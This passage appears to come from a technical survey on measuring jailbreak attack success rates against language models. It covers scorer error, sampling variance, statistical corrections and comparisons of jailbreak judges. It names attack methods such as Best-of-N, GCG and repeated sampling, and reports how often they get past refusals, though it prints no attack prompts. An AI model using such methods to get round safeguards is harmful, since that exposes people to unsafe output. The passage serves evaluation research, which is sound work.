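If the scorer is deterministic, the rate can change only when the responses change. Responses vary a good deal even when the prompts are identical. Larsen sent 876 plainly worded harmful requests to four open models of 7 to 12 billion parameters, using four temperatures and five seeds. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of the requests received more than one label across the 20 runs. At temperature 0, where the seed should make no difference, the figure was still 5% to 12%. Some of these changes are judge noise, and some are shifts between refusal and partial compliance. With only two labels, the average share of requests with more than one label falls from 24.9% to between 11.4% and 17.8% across the models, depending on how partial compliance is counted.

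The success rate is much steadier than the individual verdicts, because flips in opposite directions largely cancel. If 50 of 1,000 responses are borderline and each has an even chance of either verdict, the standard deviation of the success count is $\sqrt{50 \times 0.25}$, or about 3.5, which is roughly a third of a percentage point in the rate. According to *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025), which describes the benchmark JailbreakBench, random variation in hosted models changes success rates by at most 1% to 3%, and variation on local machines is usually negligible. A re-run with stored prompts and an unchanged target should therefore give a similar rate, though not the same list of successes.

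Adaptive attacks are harder to repeat, because each message depends on earlier replies. *Agentic Security* gives an upper limit on the chance that two runs make identical choices throughout:

$$P(\text{identical runs}) \le \bar{\kappa}^{L}$$

where $L$ is the number of choices that involve sampling and $\bar{\kappa}$ is the highest probability that any one of them comes out the same way twice. With $\bar{\kappa} = 0.95$ and 50 choices, the limit is about 8%. The overall success rates can still be close. When Monteuuis and colleagues repeated attacks with five seeds, most rates varied by no more than 20 percentage points, which is only two prompts in their ten-prompt test set.

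A bigger gap in the argument is that a deterministic scorer adds no randomness, but its mistakes depend on wording, and the target's wording varies. Kadadekar compared safety labels for the same prompts under different batch conditions, and a reviewer then read 63 cases in which a label seemed to have changed. The target's behaviour had changed in only 17. The rest were scoring artefacts, such as a refusal in different words. The third step of the argument is true of these cases only in the narrow sense that the text came from the target, which had become neither safer nor more dangerous.

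The target may also have changed. JailbreakBench published a set of attack prompts, and the success rate of one attack on OpenAI's hosted GPT models then fell to about 5%, probably because of safety patches. A re-run would correctly show that the attack had mostly stopped working, but the original rate can only be checked from the stored responses.

Even a perfectly repeatable campaign leaves uncertainty about how often other prompts of the same kind would succeed, and a deterministic scorer does not reduce that uncertainty. In an example from Beyer and colleagues, 75 of 150 prompts succeed, and the 95% interval for the underlying rate runs from about 42% to 58%.

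### Whether another team reaches the same conclusion

Another team will usually have to rebuild some of the campaign, and small technical choices can then affect the success rate. Beyer and colleagues ran one attack on Llama 3.1 8B in several set-ups that a careful researcher might choose, and its success rate ranged from 71% to 85%. With everything else equal, storing the target's weights as 8-bit instead of 16-bit numbers lowered the rate from 77% to 71%. Switching to another version of the chat template, which marks where each speaker's turn begins and ends, raised it from 77% to 85%. Without a system message (the developer's standing instructions), the rate was 47%.

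*Jailbreak Foundry* (2026) compares rebuilt attacks with their published results. For the six attacks with the largest shortfalls, the rebuilt versions averaged 16.2% below the published success rates. Closer attention to implementation details reduced this gap to 7.6%, so more than half of it came from how the attacks were rebuilt.

The number of attempts can matter more than any of this. Nguyen and colleagues sent their 50 requests to Llama 2 without any jailbreak. With one response per request, the success rate was 0% by both the phrase list and the model judge. With 100 responses per request, it was 100% by the phrase list and 50% by the judge, although some responses were incoherent or off-topic. In another experiment, an attack that rewrites requests at first led one that uses a fictional scenario by 32 percentage points. When they limited both attacks to five responses per request,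 which also meant cutting the rewriting attack from five separate searches to one, the rewriting attack trailed by 50 points.

Rankings can stay the same even when rates change. Monteuuis and colleagues found the same order of attacks whether they required one harmful verdict or ten. In Ayyagari's study, the main judge never reversed a model's overall win or loss against the baseline in ten runs, even though some verdicts flipped. The noisier judges' top three or top five did change in about half of the repeat comparisons. A claim that one attack beats another by a wide margin is therefore more likely to replicate than a claim that an attack succeeds 62% of the time.

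### Constant errors

The main objection to a fixed scorer is that it can make the same errors on every run. *Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?* (2026) documents an extreme case, a harm score that counts words from a list. A polite refusal scores 30 for calling the request "harmful and illegal" and saying "I cannot address" it, because "harm", "illegal" and "address" are all on the list. A dangerous answer that uses none of the listed words scores 0. The harm score can therefore fall after a successful attack, because the refusals and the listed words in them disappear.

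A phrase list such as garak's can also go out of date. According to *Fast Multi-dimensional Refusal Subspaces via RFM-AGOP* (2026), Llama 2 refused with set openings like "I can't", whereas Qwen 3 begins its reasoning with "Okay," whether or not it goes on to refuse. An old list may therefore miss refusals by newer models and skew comparisons with older ones.

Keeping the scorer constant removes its error from a comparison only if the error is equally large on both sides (see the next section). Beyer and colleagues found evidence that the error often differs. They ran two widely used scorers on about 5.3 million responses, and the disagreement between the scorers varied by up to about 25% depending on the target and the attack. At least one scorer must therefore be more accurate on some targets than on others.

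Testers who store responses can replace an outdated scorer without losing the comparison with earlier results, because the new scorer can process the old responses as well as the new ones. Re-scoring is more useful for this than for confirming an old score.

### The record needed for a rerun

| Item | What to record |
|---|---|
| Responses | Full text, including errors and blocked outputs, with dates |
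| Prompts | Every message sent, the attack's settings and the number of attempts |
| Target | Version and host, temperature, seed, system message, chat template, number format, maximum length |
| Scorer | Version or weights, phrase list or judge prompt, temperature and other settings, rule for reading the verdict from the output |
| Threshold | The scale of the scores and the cut-off for a success |
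| Aggregation rule | Which responses count, how several responses to one goal combine, how errors count |

Re-scoring requires the responses, the goals behind them and full details of the scorer, threshold and aggregation rule. Re-running requires everything in the table, plus the software and hardware. Larsen's paper sets a good example by listing the software versions, graphics card, batch size, seeds and judge's prompt, and by disclosing that nobody set a temperature for the Claude judge. Without that last detail, readers would have no likely explanation for the mixed labels on identical text.

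In the StrongREJECT benchmark, a judge rates how specific and how convincing a response is, each from 1 to 5. The scoring method then converts both ratings to a scale from 0 to 1 and averages them, with refusals scoring 0. Nguyen and colleagues count a response as a success if the result is above 0.5, which means the original ratings must add up to more than 6. They found that an earlier write-up of their study had left out the conversion. Anyone who averaged the raw ratings and used the same cut-off would count every response that was not a refusal as a success, since the lowest possible average is 1.

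Stored responses also let researchers find mistakes that they couldn't see in a log of verdicts alone. In *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?* (2026), a study of 400 automated penetration tests, the software recorded 91 refusals by Claude. The researchers read the stored text and found that all 91 were the same message saying the service was overloaded, not refusals.

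## Measurement theory: how scoring errors change a success rate

The same scorer can overstate the attack success rate (ASR) of one target and understate that of another. Chouldechova and colleagues use measurement theory to explain why, drawing on methods that social scientists developed to measure things nobody can observe directly, such as intelligence or the health of an economy. They ask when comparing two ASRs supports the claim that one model is safer, or one attack more effective, than another.

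### What a success rate estimates

Their framework distinguishes the scorer from the true success criterion it approximates. The true criterion, $s$, is an imaginary perfect judge that returns 1 if a response is an instance of the undesirable behaviour and 0 otherwise. If a company's policy defines that behaviour, $s$ is roughly the ruling that an expert on the policy would give. Testers rarely have such rulings for a whole campaign, so they use a scorer, $J$ (the $E$ of the earlier formula), even though their conclusions about safety are about $s$.

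The list of harmful goals also stands in for the wider population of goals the tester cares about. Together, $s$, that population and the conditions of the attack determine a true probability of success, $\alpha$, which the ASR estimates.

Chouldechova and colleagues argue that a comparison of two ASRs is meaningful if it meets two conditions. Conceptual coherence requires that the two values of $\alpha$ are worth comparing. A medical trial that compared three-year survival on the old treatment with two-year survival on the new one would fail this condition, however many patients it had. Measurement validity requires that each ASR accurately estimates its own $\alpha$. Confidence intervals don't establish either condition because they only account for sampling variation.

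### Rates that answer different questions

Their main example of incoherence is the comparison mentioned earlier between Generation Exploitation, which was given 392 responses per goal, and GCG, which was given one. Generation Exploitation samples responses under 49 combinations of settings such as temperature, while GCG searches for a string of text to add to the prompt. Huang and colleagues had reported a success rate of 89% for Generation Exploitation, their own method, compared with 31% for GCG. The 89% estimates the chance that at least one of 392 responses succeeds, and the 31% estimates the chance that a single response does.

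To test how much the settings mattered, Chouldechova and colleagues repeated the experiment with the same 100 goals and added two higher temperatures. They collected 49 responses per goal under each combination of settings. On the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 Chat, the success rate for a single response stayed near 20% except at the highest temperatures, but the share of goals with at least one success in 49 responses rose steadily with temperature.

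Suppose 20 of 100 goals succeed every time and the other 80 never do. The success rate is then 20% whether we score one response per goal or the best of 49. If instead every goal succeeds on 20% of responses, the rate for one response is still 20%, but almost every goal succeeds at least once in 49 tries. Raising the temperature moved Llama 2 part of the way from the first pattern to the second, because the chance of success fell for many goals and rose from practically zero to a small chance for others.

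Repeated sampling can also make a jailbreak look more effective than it is. Chu and colleagues compared 17 jailbreak methods, allowing about 50 attempts per goal, with a baseline of one response to each unmodified goal. On the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 Chat, the baseline scored 31%, the best jailbreak scored 88% and most of the others scored below 60%. Chouldechova and colleagues gave the baseline 50 attempts too, on the same model at a temperature of 2.0, and its success rate was 83%. The two studies used different scorers, so the 83% and the 88% are not strictly comparable. Still, many of those jailbreaks may add little to repeated sampling with the unmodified goal.

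Nguyen and colleagues likewise recommend giving the unmodified requests as many attempts as the attack gets. They also suggest plotting success against the number of attempts, which would distinguish a model that rarely fails on any one attempt from one that withstands repeated attempts.

### "Harmful" goals that break no policy

Like all the problems so far, a poor choice of goals could arise even with a perfect scorer. It undermines measurement validity before the target has responded. Chu and colleagues wrote 160 goals, ten for each of 16 categories drawn from the usage policies of companies such as OpenAI and Google. Without any jailbreak, success rates ranged from 31% to 52% across models, and in some categories they reached 80% to 94%.

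Chouldechova and colleagues read the goals and found that many were innocuous. The adult content category included a request for tips on using adult dating apps and a question about how subscriptions to adult websites work. Answering these would not violate the policies under any reasonable reading.

They then checked the ten goals on political activities against the OpenAI policy that was probably in force at the time. Complying with one goal would clearly have broken the policy, complying with two clearly would not have, and the other seven were borderline. Many of the goals asked whether the model could do something forbidden but didn't give it enough detail to do it. When one asked for help producing many campaign posts, Llama 3 asked for more information and wrote no posts. It refused the one goal that was a clear violation.

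Chu and colleagues reported success rates above 80% in this category for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and took this as a failure to enforce OpenAI's ban on political activities. But most of those successes may not have broken any rule. Classifying the ten goals requires judgement, and other readers might classify some borderline cases differently (a later section covers disagreement over what counts as harm).

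Success rates are also hard to compare across categories when the goals differ in severity. If the adult content goals are mild and the hate speech goals are extreme, a higher success rate for adult content may only mean that the test was easier.

### How scoring errors enter the rate

Suppose now that the goals are sound and each gets one response. Of $N$ responses, $\alpha N$ are truly harmful, and the scorer flags a share of these equal to its true positive rate (TPR). The remaining $(1-\alpha)N$ are harmless, and the scorer flags a share equal to its false positive rate (FPR). Adding the two groups of flags and dividing by $N$ gives the ASR that the campaign will report on average:

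$$\mathbb{E}(\mathrm{ASR}) = \mathrm{TPR}\cdot\alpha + \mathrm{FPR}\cdot(1-\alpha)$$

In the earlier example of 1,000 responses, this is $0.9 \times 0.1 + 0.1 \times 0.9 = 0.18$, against a true rate of 0.10. Subtracting $\alpha$ from both sides gives the bias:

$$\mathbb{E}(\mathrm{ASR}) - \alpha = \mathrm{FPR}\cdot(1-\alpha) - (1-\mathrm{TPR})\cdot\alpha$$

The bias is the share of responses that are false alarms minus the share that are missed harms. The two can cancel out, so a scorer may report the right rate while misjudging many individual responses. They cancel when

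$$\alpha = \frac{\mathrm{FPR}}{\mathrm{FPR} + 1 - \mathrm{TPR}}$$

The scorer overstates the true success rate when that rate is below the point where false positives and false negatives cancel out, and understates it above that point. With a TPR of 0.9 and an FPR of 0.1, the point is 50%. With an FPR of 0.3, as in an example in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, it is 75%. Scorers are therefore more likely to overstate than understate the rate for well-defended targets, which produce few harmful responses to miss and many harmless ones to flag by mistake.

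If the TPR and FPR are the same for two targets, the scorer will on average rank them correctly, but it will shrink the gap between them:

$$\mathbb{E}(\mathrm{ASR}_A) - \mathbb{E}(\mathrm{ASR}_B) = (\mathrm{TPR} - \mathrm{FPR})(\alpha_A - \alpha_B)$$

For example, a safety filter might cut the true rate from 30% to 10%. A scorer with a TPR of 0.9 and an FPR of 0.1 would report a fall from 34% to 18%. The true rate would fall by two-thirds, but the reported rate would fall by less than half.

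### One scorer, two targets

The ranking of targets can be wrong if the scorer's error rates differ between them. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, both targets have a true attack success rate (ASR) of 50% and the scorer is 80% accurate on each, yet the expected measured ASR is 46% for one and 60% for the other.

These figures determine the error rates. When half the responses are harmful, accuracy is the average of TPR and $1 - \mathrm{FPR}$, so an accuracy of 0.8 means that $\mathrm{TPR} - \mathrm{FPR} = 0.6$. The ASR is the average of TPR and FPR, so $\mathrm{TPR} + \mathrm{FPR}$ is 0.92 for target A and 1.20 for target B. The table shows the result for 1,000 responses from each target.

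| | Target A | Target B |
|---|---|---|
| True positive rate | 0.76 | 0.90 |
| False positive rate | 0.16 | 0.30 |
| Harmful responses flagged, of 500 | 380 | 450 |
| Harmless responses flagged, of 500 | 80 | 150 |
| Wrong verdicts in total | 200 | 200 |
| Reported ASR | 46% | 60% |

The scorer makes 200 mistakes on each target, but most are misses on A and false alarms on B. Its accuracy is the same on both targets, so reporting accuracy for each one would not reveal the false gap of 14 percentage points.

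A scorer's error rates can differ between target models because the models write differently. Andriushchenko and colleagues found that both their rule-based scorer and their GPT-4 judge often misclassified Claude 2.1's distinctive safe responses as harmful, which rarely happened with other models. Attacks can also change error rates. Some add gibberish to the prompt, which may produce confused responses that a scorer wrongly counts as successes. Huang and colleagues filtered out responses that contained only an end-of-text marker because the classifier they used had flagged them. Error rates could also shift between two tests of the same model if a safety update changes how it words its refusals.

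A comparison can be fair without a common scorer. Chouldechova and colleagues give the example of measuring toxic speech by a system in Canada, where English and French are both official languages. The tester needs one definition of toxic speech but may need different procedures for the two languages. Two scorers that have each done well against human labels in their own language could give a fairer comparison than a single scorer that works well only in English. They recommend reporting a scorer's performance separately for each target and each attack.

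### More attempts, more false alarms

A single false flag can be enough to count a goal as reached, as in the earlier example of 20 attempts. If the scorer's errors are independent, the chance of at least one false flag in $K$ harmless responses is $1 - (1-f)^K$, where $f$ is the false positive rate. When $f$ is 1%, Nguyen and colleagues calculate a 39.5% chance after 50 attempts. After 392 attempts the chance is 98%, so a target that never produced anything harmful could have an ASR of 98% even though the scorer judges about 99% of responses correctly.

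In practice, scoring errors are seldom independent, because responses to the same goal tend to be similar. In the extreme case, a scorer might flag every response to one goal in a hundred and none of the responses to the others. Its false positive rate per response would still be 1%, but 392 attempts at each goal would produce false successes on only 1% of goals. The error rate per response therefore doesn't determine the error rate per goal. Testers need to measure the error rate per goal by checking the whole procedure, including how it chooses among responses.

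Extra attempts make missed harms less of a problem. If a goal produces several harmful responses, the scorer only needs to catch one of them to count the goal as a success. As the number of attempts grows, false alarms become the larger problem.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) examines Best-of-N, an attack that keeps sending random variations of a prompt until one works. A single flagged response gave very little confidence that the target had produced anything harmful. The paper recommends collecting several flagged responses per goal before counting a success. Doing so should help when the scorer's errors are independent, but less when the scorer repeats the same mistake on similar responses.

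Nguyen and colleagues also read some of the responses from their experiment with 100 attempts per request, in which the phrase list gave a success rate of 100% and the model judge gave 50%. By an informal count, about 42% of the requests had led to a real success.

### Correcting for known error rates

Since the bias follows a formula, a tester who knows the TPR and FPR can reverse it. Solving for $\alpha$ gives

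$$\hat\alpha = \frac{\mathrm{ASR} - \mathrm{FPR}}{\mathrm{TPR} - \mathrm{FPR}}$$

This is the Rogan–Gladen estimator, published in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. In the example of 1,000 responses, it gives $(0.18 - 0.10)/(0.90 - 0.10) = 10\%$, the correct rate. For targets A and B, it gives 50% each if the tester uses each target's own error rates.

The estimator works badly when the TPR and FPR are close. If they are equal, the scorer flags harmful and harmless responses equally often, so its verdicts carry no information and the formula divides by zero. If they differ by only 0.1, any error in the numerator grows tenfold. The formula can also give a negative rate. With a TPR of 0.9 and an FPR of 0.1, a reported ASR of 5% becomes about −6%, which testers would normally replace with zero.

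In practice, the TPR and FPR are estimates from a calibration set of hand-labelled responses, and their uncertainty adds to the uncertainty in the ASR. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* gives a confidence interval that accounts for both sources of uncertainty. In simulations with 1,000 scored items and 200 calibration labels, this interval contained the true value about 95% of the time. The ordinary interval around the uncorrected rate almost never did, except at a few values of the true rate where the judge's errors roughly cancelled.

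A bigger risk is using the wrong error rates. If a tester pooled the calibration labels for A and B equally, the true and false positive rates would be 0.83 and 0.23. The corrected ASRs would then be 38% for A and 62% for B. The correction would widen the false gap from 14 points to 23, because it divides the gap by 0.6.

### Multiplying by precision

A simpler correction multiplies the ASR by the scorer's precision, which people can estimate by checking only flagged responses. For target B, 450 of the 600 flags are correct, so the precision is 0.75 and the corrected rate is $0.60 \times 0.75 = 0.45$.

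The true rate is 0.50. Multiplying by precision removes the false alarms but does not add the 50 harmful responses that the scorer missed. The result always equals $\mathrm{TPR}\cdot\alpha$, so it falls below the true rate $\alpha$ unless the scorer catches every harmful response. For target A, where the scorer missed more harmful responses, the result is 0.38. Two equally dangerous targets would still appear to differ by 7 percentage points.

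This correction is reasonable for a scorer that flags too many outputs as harmful but misses few harmful ones. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) uses it for that reason, with factors of about 0.6, and also reports the uncorrected rates. In one case described in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, Best-of-N had the highest ASR of the attacks before the correction and the lowest after it.

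Precision also changes with the true rate, so testers can't assume that the precision measured in one campaign will hold in another. A scorer with a TPR of 0.9 and an FPR of 0.1 has a precision of 50% when a tenth of responses are harmful and 90% when half are.

### Auditing flagged and unflagged responses

A tester can find both kinds of error by having people label a random sample of the flagged responses and another of the unflagged ones. In the example of 1,000 responses, the scorer flagged 180 and passed 820. Suppose reviewers check 100 from each group and find 50 harmful responses among the flags and 1 among the rest. Scaling each share up to the size of its group gives

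$$\hat\alpha = \frac{180 \times 0.50 + 820 \times 0.01}{1000} = \frac{90 + 8.2}{1000} \approx 9.8\%$$

The scaling matters because the audit over-represents flagged responses by design. Counting harmful responses in the audit without scaling would give 51 out of 200, or about 26%.

The usual approximation for the standard error is

$$\sqrt{0.18^2 \times \frac{0.50 \times 0.50}{100} + 0.82^2 \times \frac{0.01 \times 0.99}{100}} \approx 0.012$$

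This gives a 95% interval from about 7.4% to 12.2%. The approximation is poor for the unflagged group, though, because reviewers found only one harmful response in that group's audit sample. An exact 95% interval for 1 in 100 runs from about 0.03% to 5.4%, so the 820 unflagged responses could plausibly include as many as 45 harmful ones. The estimate is also sensitive to individual labels, since each audited response in this group represents 8.2 responses. If the reviewers had found three harmful responses instead of one, the estimate would have been 11.5%.

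Auditing only the flagged responses covers most of the harmful ones but can't reveal those the scorer missed. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) audited both flagged and unflagged responses and found that its scorer flagged only 2.3% of harmless responses but missed 23.6% of harmful ones.

An audit estimates how often the reviewers would call a response harmful. This rate equals $\alpha$ only if the reviewers apply the intended criterion correctly. Auditing responses also cannot correct a list of goals that do not violate any policy.

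### Getting more from the same labels

Human labels are expensive, so recent work on model judges examines how to combine a few of them with many automated verdicts. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) compares the Rogan–Gladen estimator with prediction-powered inference (PPI). In PPI, people label a random sample of responses, and the tester calculates how far the scorer's rate exceeds the human rate in that sample, then subtracts the difference from the scorer's overall ASR. If the scorer flags 36 of 200 sampled responses and people label 20 harmful, the difference is 8 percentage points, and an overall ASR of 18% becomes 10%.

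PPI++, a refinement of PPI, weights the scorer's verdicts by how informative they are. If the scorer is useless, PPI++ uses only the human labels. Chen and colleagues show that for yes-or-no verdicts, PPI++ is as precise in large samples as the best possible estimator for this design. That estimator, like the audit, estimates the harmful share separately among flagged and unflagged responses. They also prove that even plain PPI has a lower large-sample variance than Rogan–Gladen.

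The table applies the large-sample variance formulas to the earlier example (true rate 10%, TPR 0.9, FPR 0.1). It assumes 200 human labels and an unlimited number of scored responses.

| Method | 95% margin of error (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Rogan–Gladen, random calibration sample | ±5.2 |
| Plain PPI, random sample | ±4.2 |
| Human labels only, random sample | ±4.2 |
| PPI++, random sample | ±3.2 |
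| Audit of 100 flagged and 100 unflagged | ±2.5 |

Here, labelling 200 random responses by hand and ignoring the scorer gives a more precise estimate than the Rogan–Gladen correction. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* derives when each method is more precise. With a TPR of 0.9 and an FPR of 0.1, the corrected rate has the lower variance only if the true rate is between about 17% and 83%. The paper tested seven judges on human preferences between chatbot answers, and none was accurate enough to make the corrected rate more precise than human labels alone. One judge was accurate enough on an easier benchmark.

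Rogan–Gladen has the advantage that testers can reuse the labels. PPI and the audit need fresh labels for each campaign, because the harmful share among flagged responses changes with the true rate. Rogan–Gladen remains unbiased when the true rate changes, as long as the TPR and FPR are known and stay the same. But reusing one calibration set for several targets assumes that the scorer has the same error rates on all of them, which Chouldechova and colleagues doubt.

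*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that correcting two models' scores with shared error rates can make the comparison between them less accurate. Fiedler had model judges mark Gemma 3's and Qwen 2.5's answers to exam questions with known answers. In biology, Gemma's true accuracy was 4.8 percentage points higher than Qwen's, but one judge's raw verdicts put it 12.7 points lower. The correction widened that gap to 33 points, with a confidence interval that excluded zero. For this judge, the difference between the true positive rate and the false positive rate was 0.38 on Qwen's answers but only 0.09 on Gemma's.

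Using separate error rates for each model removed the false certainty, but the interval then ran from −64 to +53 points. PPI++ got the direction right but estimated the gap at 14.9 points, which was too large. These judges were marking exam answers, but the same formulas apply to scoring harm.

Fiedler recommends estimating $\mathrm{TPR} - \mathrm{FPR}$ for each model and being wary of shared corrections if the values differ. He adds that similar values are not enough to justify a shared correction. For targets A and B, $\mathrm{TPR} - \mathrm{FPR}$ is 0.6 in both cases, yet a shared correction still widens the false gap between them, so testers need to compare the TPR and the FPR separately. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) objects to estimating the error rates first and adjusting the result afterwards, and proposes a constrained maximum-likelihood method instead.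 When the scorer is poor or its errors vary between models, Fiedler advises making a weaker claim rather than choosing whichever correction gives the most favourable result.

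## Comparisons of automated scores with human labels

All the corrections above need an estimate of how often the scorer is wrong. To get one, researchers choose a set of responses, have one or more annotators label them using a definition of success, and settle disagreements, often by majority vote. They then run the scorer on the same responses and calculate its accuracy, precision, recall or kappa, treating the human labels as correct.

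Comparing automated scores with human labels measures how often a scorer agrees with a particular group of people on a particular set of responses. It can't isolate the cause of a disagreement, because the responses differ in many ways and the human labels are sometimes wrong. Published results range from almost perfect agreement to agreement little better than chance, sometimes for the same scorer.

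### Studies that found close agreement

Biskupski and Kleber (2026), in *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems*, tested 37 general-purpose language models as judges, using five kinds of prompt and 534 items that one annotator had labelled. Six of their eight datasets cover undesirable output, such as instructions for illegal activity, personal information and malicious code. The other two, with 118 items in total, test whether a judge can recognise true statements and statements with similar meanings. The labels are roughly balanced between positive and negative.

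The researchers first dropped models that often failed to return a verdict in a format their program could read, then models that agreed poorly with the annotator or ran too slowly. Twelve models and three kinds of prompt remained. GPT-4o with a prompt to reason step by step did best, with an F1 score of 0.96. Several open models with 32 billion or more parameters also did well. When the researchers ran each remaining judge five times at temperature 0, its verdicts agreed at least 95.5% of the time.

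Asking a model to review its own first verdict worsened the results for nearly every combination. Models trained specifically as judges or safety filters also did worse on average than Qwen2.5 7B, a small general-purpose model. Most of the filters could not adapt to criteria outside their training, such as harm to a brand's reputation.

A judge's F1 score on balanced data is higher than it would be in most red-teaming campaigns. A judge that flags 96% of harmful responses and 4% of harmless ones has an F1 of 0.96 if half the responses are harmful. If only 10% are harmful, the measured attack success rate is 13.2%, and more than a quarter of the judge's flags are wrong.

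Only 34 of the 534 items were jailbreak attempts. The step-by-step prompt failed most often on these, with models of up to 32 billion parameters returning readable verdicts for only 74% to 85% of them. Biskupski and Kleber weighted each dataset by its number of usable verdicts when averaging the F1 scores, which further reduced the influence of the jailbreak items. Their study is good evidence that capable judges recognise openly harmful answers to direct questions, but weak evidence about how well they judge responses to attacks.

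*IndicSafeEval* (Mondal, Mamta and colleagues, 2026) checked an automated judge against human scores on responses to attacks. The prompts used persuasion, such as appeals to authority, to get harmful content from five open models in Hindi, Bengali, Marathi and Punjabi. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scored each response from 1 (a clear refusal) to 5 (full compliance), based on the target model's usage policy. Native speakers scored 100 responses in each language using the same rules.

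| Language | Kappa, five-point scores | Kappa, harmful or not | ASR, human labels | ASR, judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hindi | 0.70 | 0.84 | 49% | 54% |
| Bengali | 0.82 | 0.89 | 80% | 88% |
| Marathi | 0.73 | 0.81 | 71% | 78% |
| Punjabi | 0.84 | 1.00 | 68% | 72% |

(The paper's text gives 0.84 instead of 0.89 for the second Bengali kappa.) Agreement was higher on the yes-or-no question in every language. If a person scores a response 4 and the judge scores it 5, they disagree on the scale but agree that the response is harmful. The ordinary kappa formula treats a 4 and a 5 as a full disagreement, the same as a 1 and a 5.

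The yes-or-no comparison counted scores of 3 and above as harmful, whereas the attack success rate counted only 4 and 5. This probably explains why the judge's success rate in Punjabi was 4 points higher than people's despite perfect agreement on the yes-or-no labels. They agreed on which responses scored at least 3, but not on which scored at least 4. Some targets often receive a 3. In Punjabi, the judge gave that score to 24.6% of the responses from Llama 3.1 8B, and counting these as successes would raise the model's rate from 65% to 90%. The high kappas therefore don't show how well the judge and people agree at the cut-off of 4 used for the published success rates.

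Papers on other subjects often include a smaller check of their own judge. In *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026), Llama Guard 3 agreed with human raters on 94.8% of 97 responses, with a kappa of 0.90. All five errors were harmless responses flagged as harmful, so measured attack success was slightly too high.

*Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* (2025) reports a bias in the other direction. Its judge agreed with the human labels on 86.7% of 270 responses, and 94.4% of its flags were correct. The paper's false negative rate of 9.6% is 26 misses divided by all 270 responses. The published figures imply that about 195 responses were harmful, so the judge missed about 13% of those. Similarly, the false positive rate of 3.7% becomes about 13% when calculated over only the harmless responses. On this sample, the success rate would be 66% by the judge's labels and 72%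 by the human labels.

### Six jailbreak evaluators on the same data

Each of these studies used its own data, so their results don't show which scorer is best. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*, from September 2026, compares six scorers on two sets of human-labelled responses.

HarmBench's classifier and JailbreakBench's model judge each give a single verdict. JailbreakRadar's judge counts a response as a success only if it adds something beyond the prompt, provides, or shows willingness to provide, some of the requested information, and stays relevant to the original request. StrongREJECT checks for a refusal and then rates how specific and convincing the response is. JailMeter extracts the relevant passages before judging them.

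JADES breaks the request into sub-questions, weights them by importance and scores the answer to each. For the café's soup recipe, the sub-questions might cover the ingredients (weight 0.5), the quantities (0.3) and the method (0.2). If a response lists all the ingredients, gives half the quantities and omits the method, its score is $0.5 \times 1 + 0.3 \times 0.5 + 0.2 \times 0 = 0.65$. JADES counts a response that scores above 0.25 as at least a partial success.

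Five of the six methods need a general language model as a judge, and the study used the same Qwen model for all five. Differences in their results therefore come mainly from the methods, although running the judge at temperature 1 added some noise.

The JailbreakQR dataset contains 400 responses from four older models to five attacks. Three annotators labelled each response as failed, partially successful or successful, and the comparison counts partial successes as successes. The JailMeter-Eva dataset contains 330 responses from GPT-4o mini to eight attacks, and 73 of the responses count as successes. It leaves out refusals, which makes it harder to score.

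JADES was the most accurate on both datasets, with 92.3% accuracy on JailbreakQR and 95.2% on JailMeter-Eva. StrongREJECT came second, with 89.5% and 93.0%. HarmBench's classifier also did well on JailbreakQR, with 88.3%. JailbreakBench and JailbreakRadar were noticeably less accurate on both datasets.

Accuracy overstates how well scorers perform on JailMeter-Eva, because a scorer that flagged nothing would reach 78%. JailbreakBench's judge had 85.5% accuracy on this dataset but only 64.7% precision. Its published scores imply that it flagged 85 responses, 30 of them wrongly, and missed 18 of the 73 successes. Many of these errors cancel out, so its labels would give a success rate of 25.8%, close to the 22.1% from human labels. JADES made far fewer errors (about 10 false alarms and 6 misses), and its labels would give 23.3%.

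*An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* attributes the success of JADES and StrongREJECT to the way both split the judgement into smaller questions. The results only partly fit this explanation. JailbreakRadar has three explicit criteria and still did poorly. JailMeter also works in stages, yet on JailMeter-Eva it ranked below HarmBench's classifier, which doesn't. A scorer can also do worse because it defines success differently from the annotators. JailbreakRadar's criteria, for example, count a mere expression of willingness as success.

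The datasets may also favour certain scorers. JADES introduced JailbreakQR and JailMeter introduced JailMeter-Eva, so each dataset may reflect the same assumptions about success as the scorer from the same paper. JADES's result on JailMeter-Eva is therefore more convincing than its result on JailbreakQR, although its lead over StrongREJECT there is only about 7 of the 330 responses. Its lead over JailbreakBench's judge, about 32 responses, is much less likely to be noise.

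### From precision and recall to a success rate

*How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (Gao, 2026) found much larger differences between scorers. It compared HarmBench's classifier with three small models used as judges on 596 completions from HarmBench's validation data. Three people had labelled each completion, and the majority label was taken as correct. The judges' prompt asked whether the response actually complied with the request by providing harmful content.

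A scorer's precision and recall on a set of responses determine the success rate it reports for that set. The number of correct flags equals the number of flags times precision, and also the number of harmful responses times recall. Setting these equal and dividing by the number of responses gives

$$\text{reported ASR} = \text{true rate} \times \frac{\text{recall}}{\text{precision}}$$

Gao's figures imply that about 270 of the 596 completions were harmful, a true rate of 45%. The last column of the table shows the formula's result at that rate.

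| Scorer | Precision | Recall | Recall ÷ precision | Reported ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 0.835 | 0.974 | 1.17 | 53% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 0.810 | 0.648 | 0.80 | 36% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.940 | 0.174 | 0.19 | 8% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.889 | 0.059 | 0.07 | 3% |

Qwen2.5 7B has the highest precision of the four, but its reported rate is less than a fifth of the true rate because it misses most harmful responses. Checking only the responses it flagged would turn up almost no errors. Phi-3.5-mini makes more than twice as many errors as HarmBench's classifier, but its reported rate is about as close to the true rate because its 41 false alarms offset some of its 95 misses.

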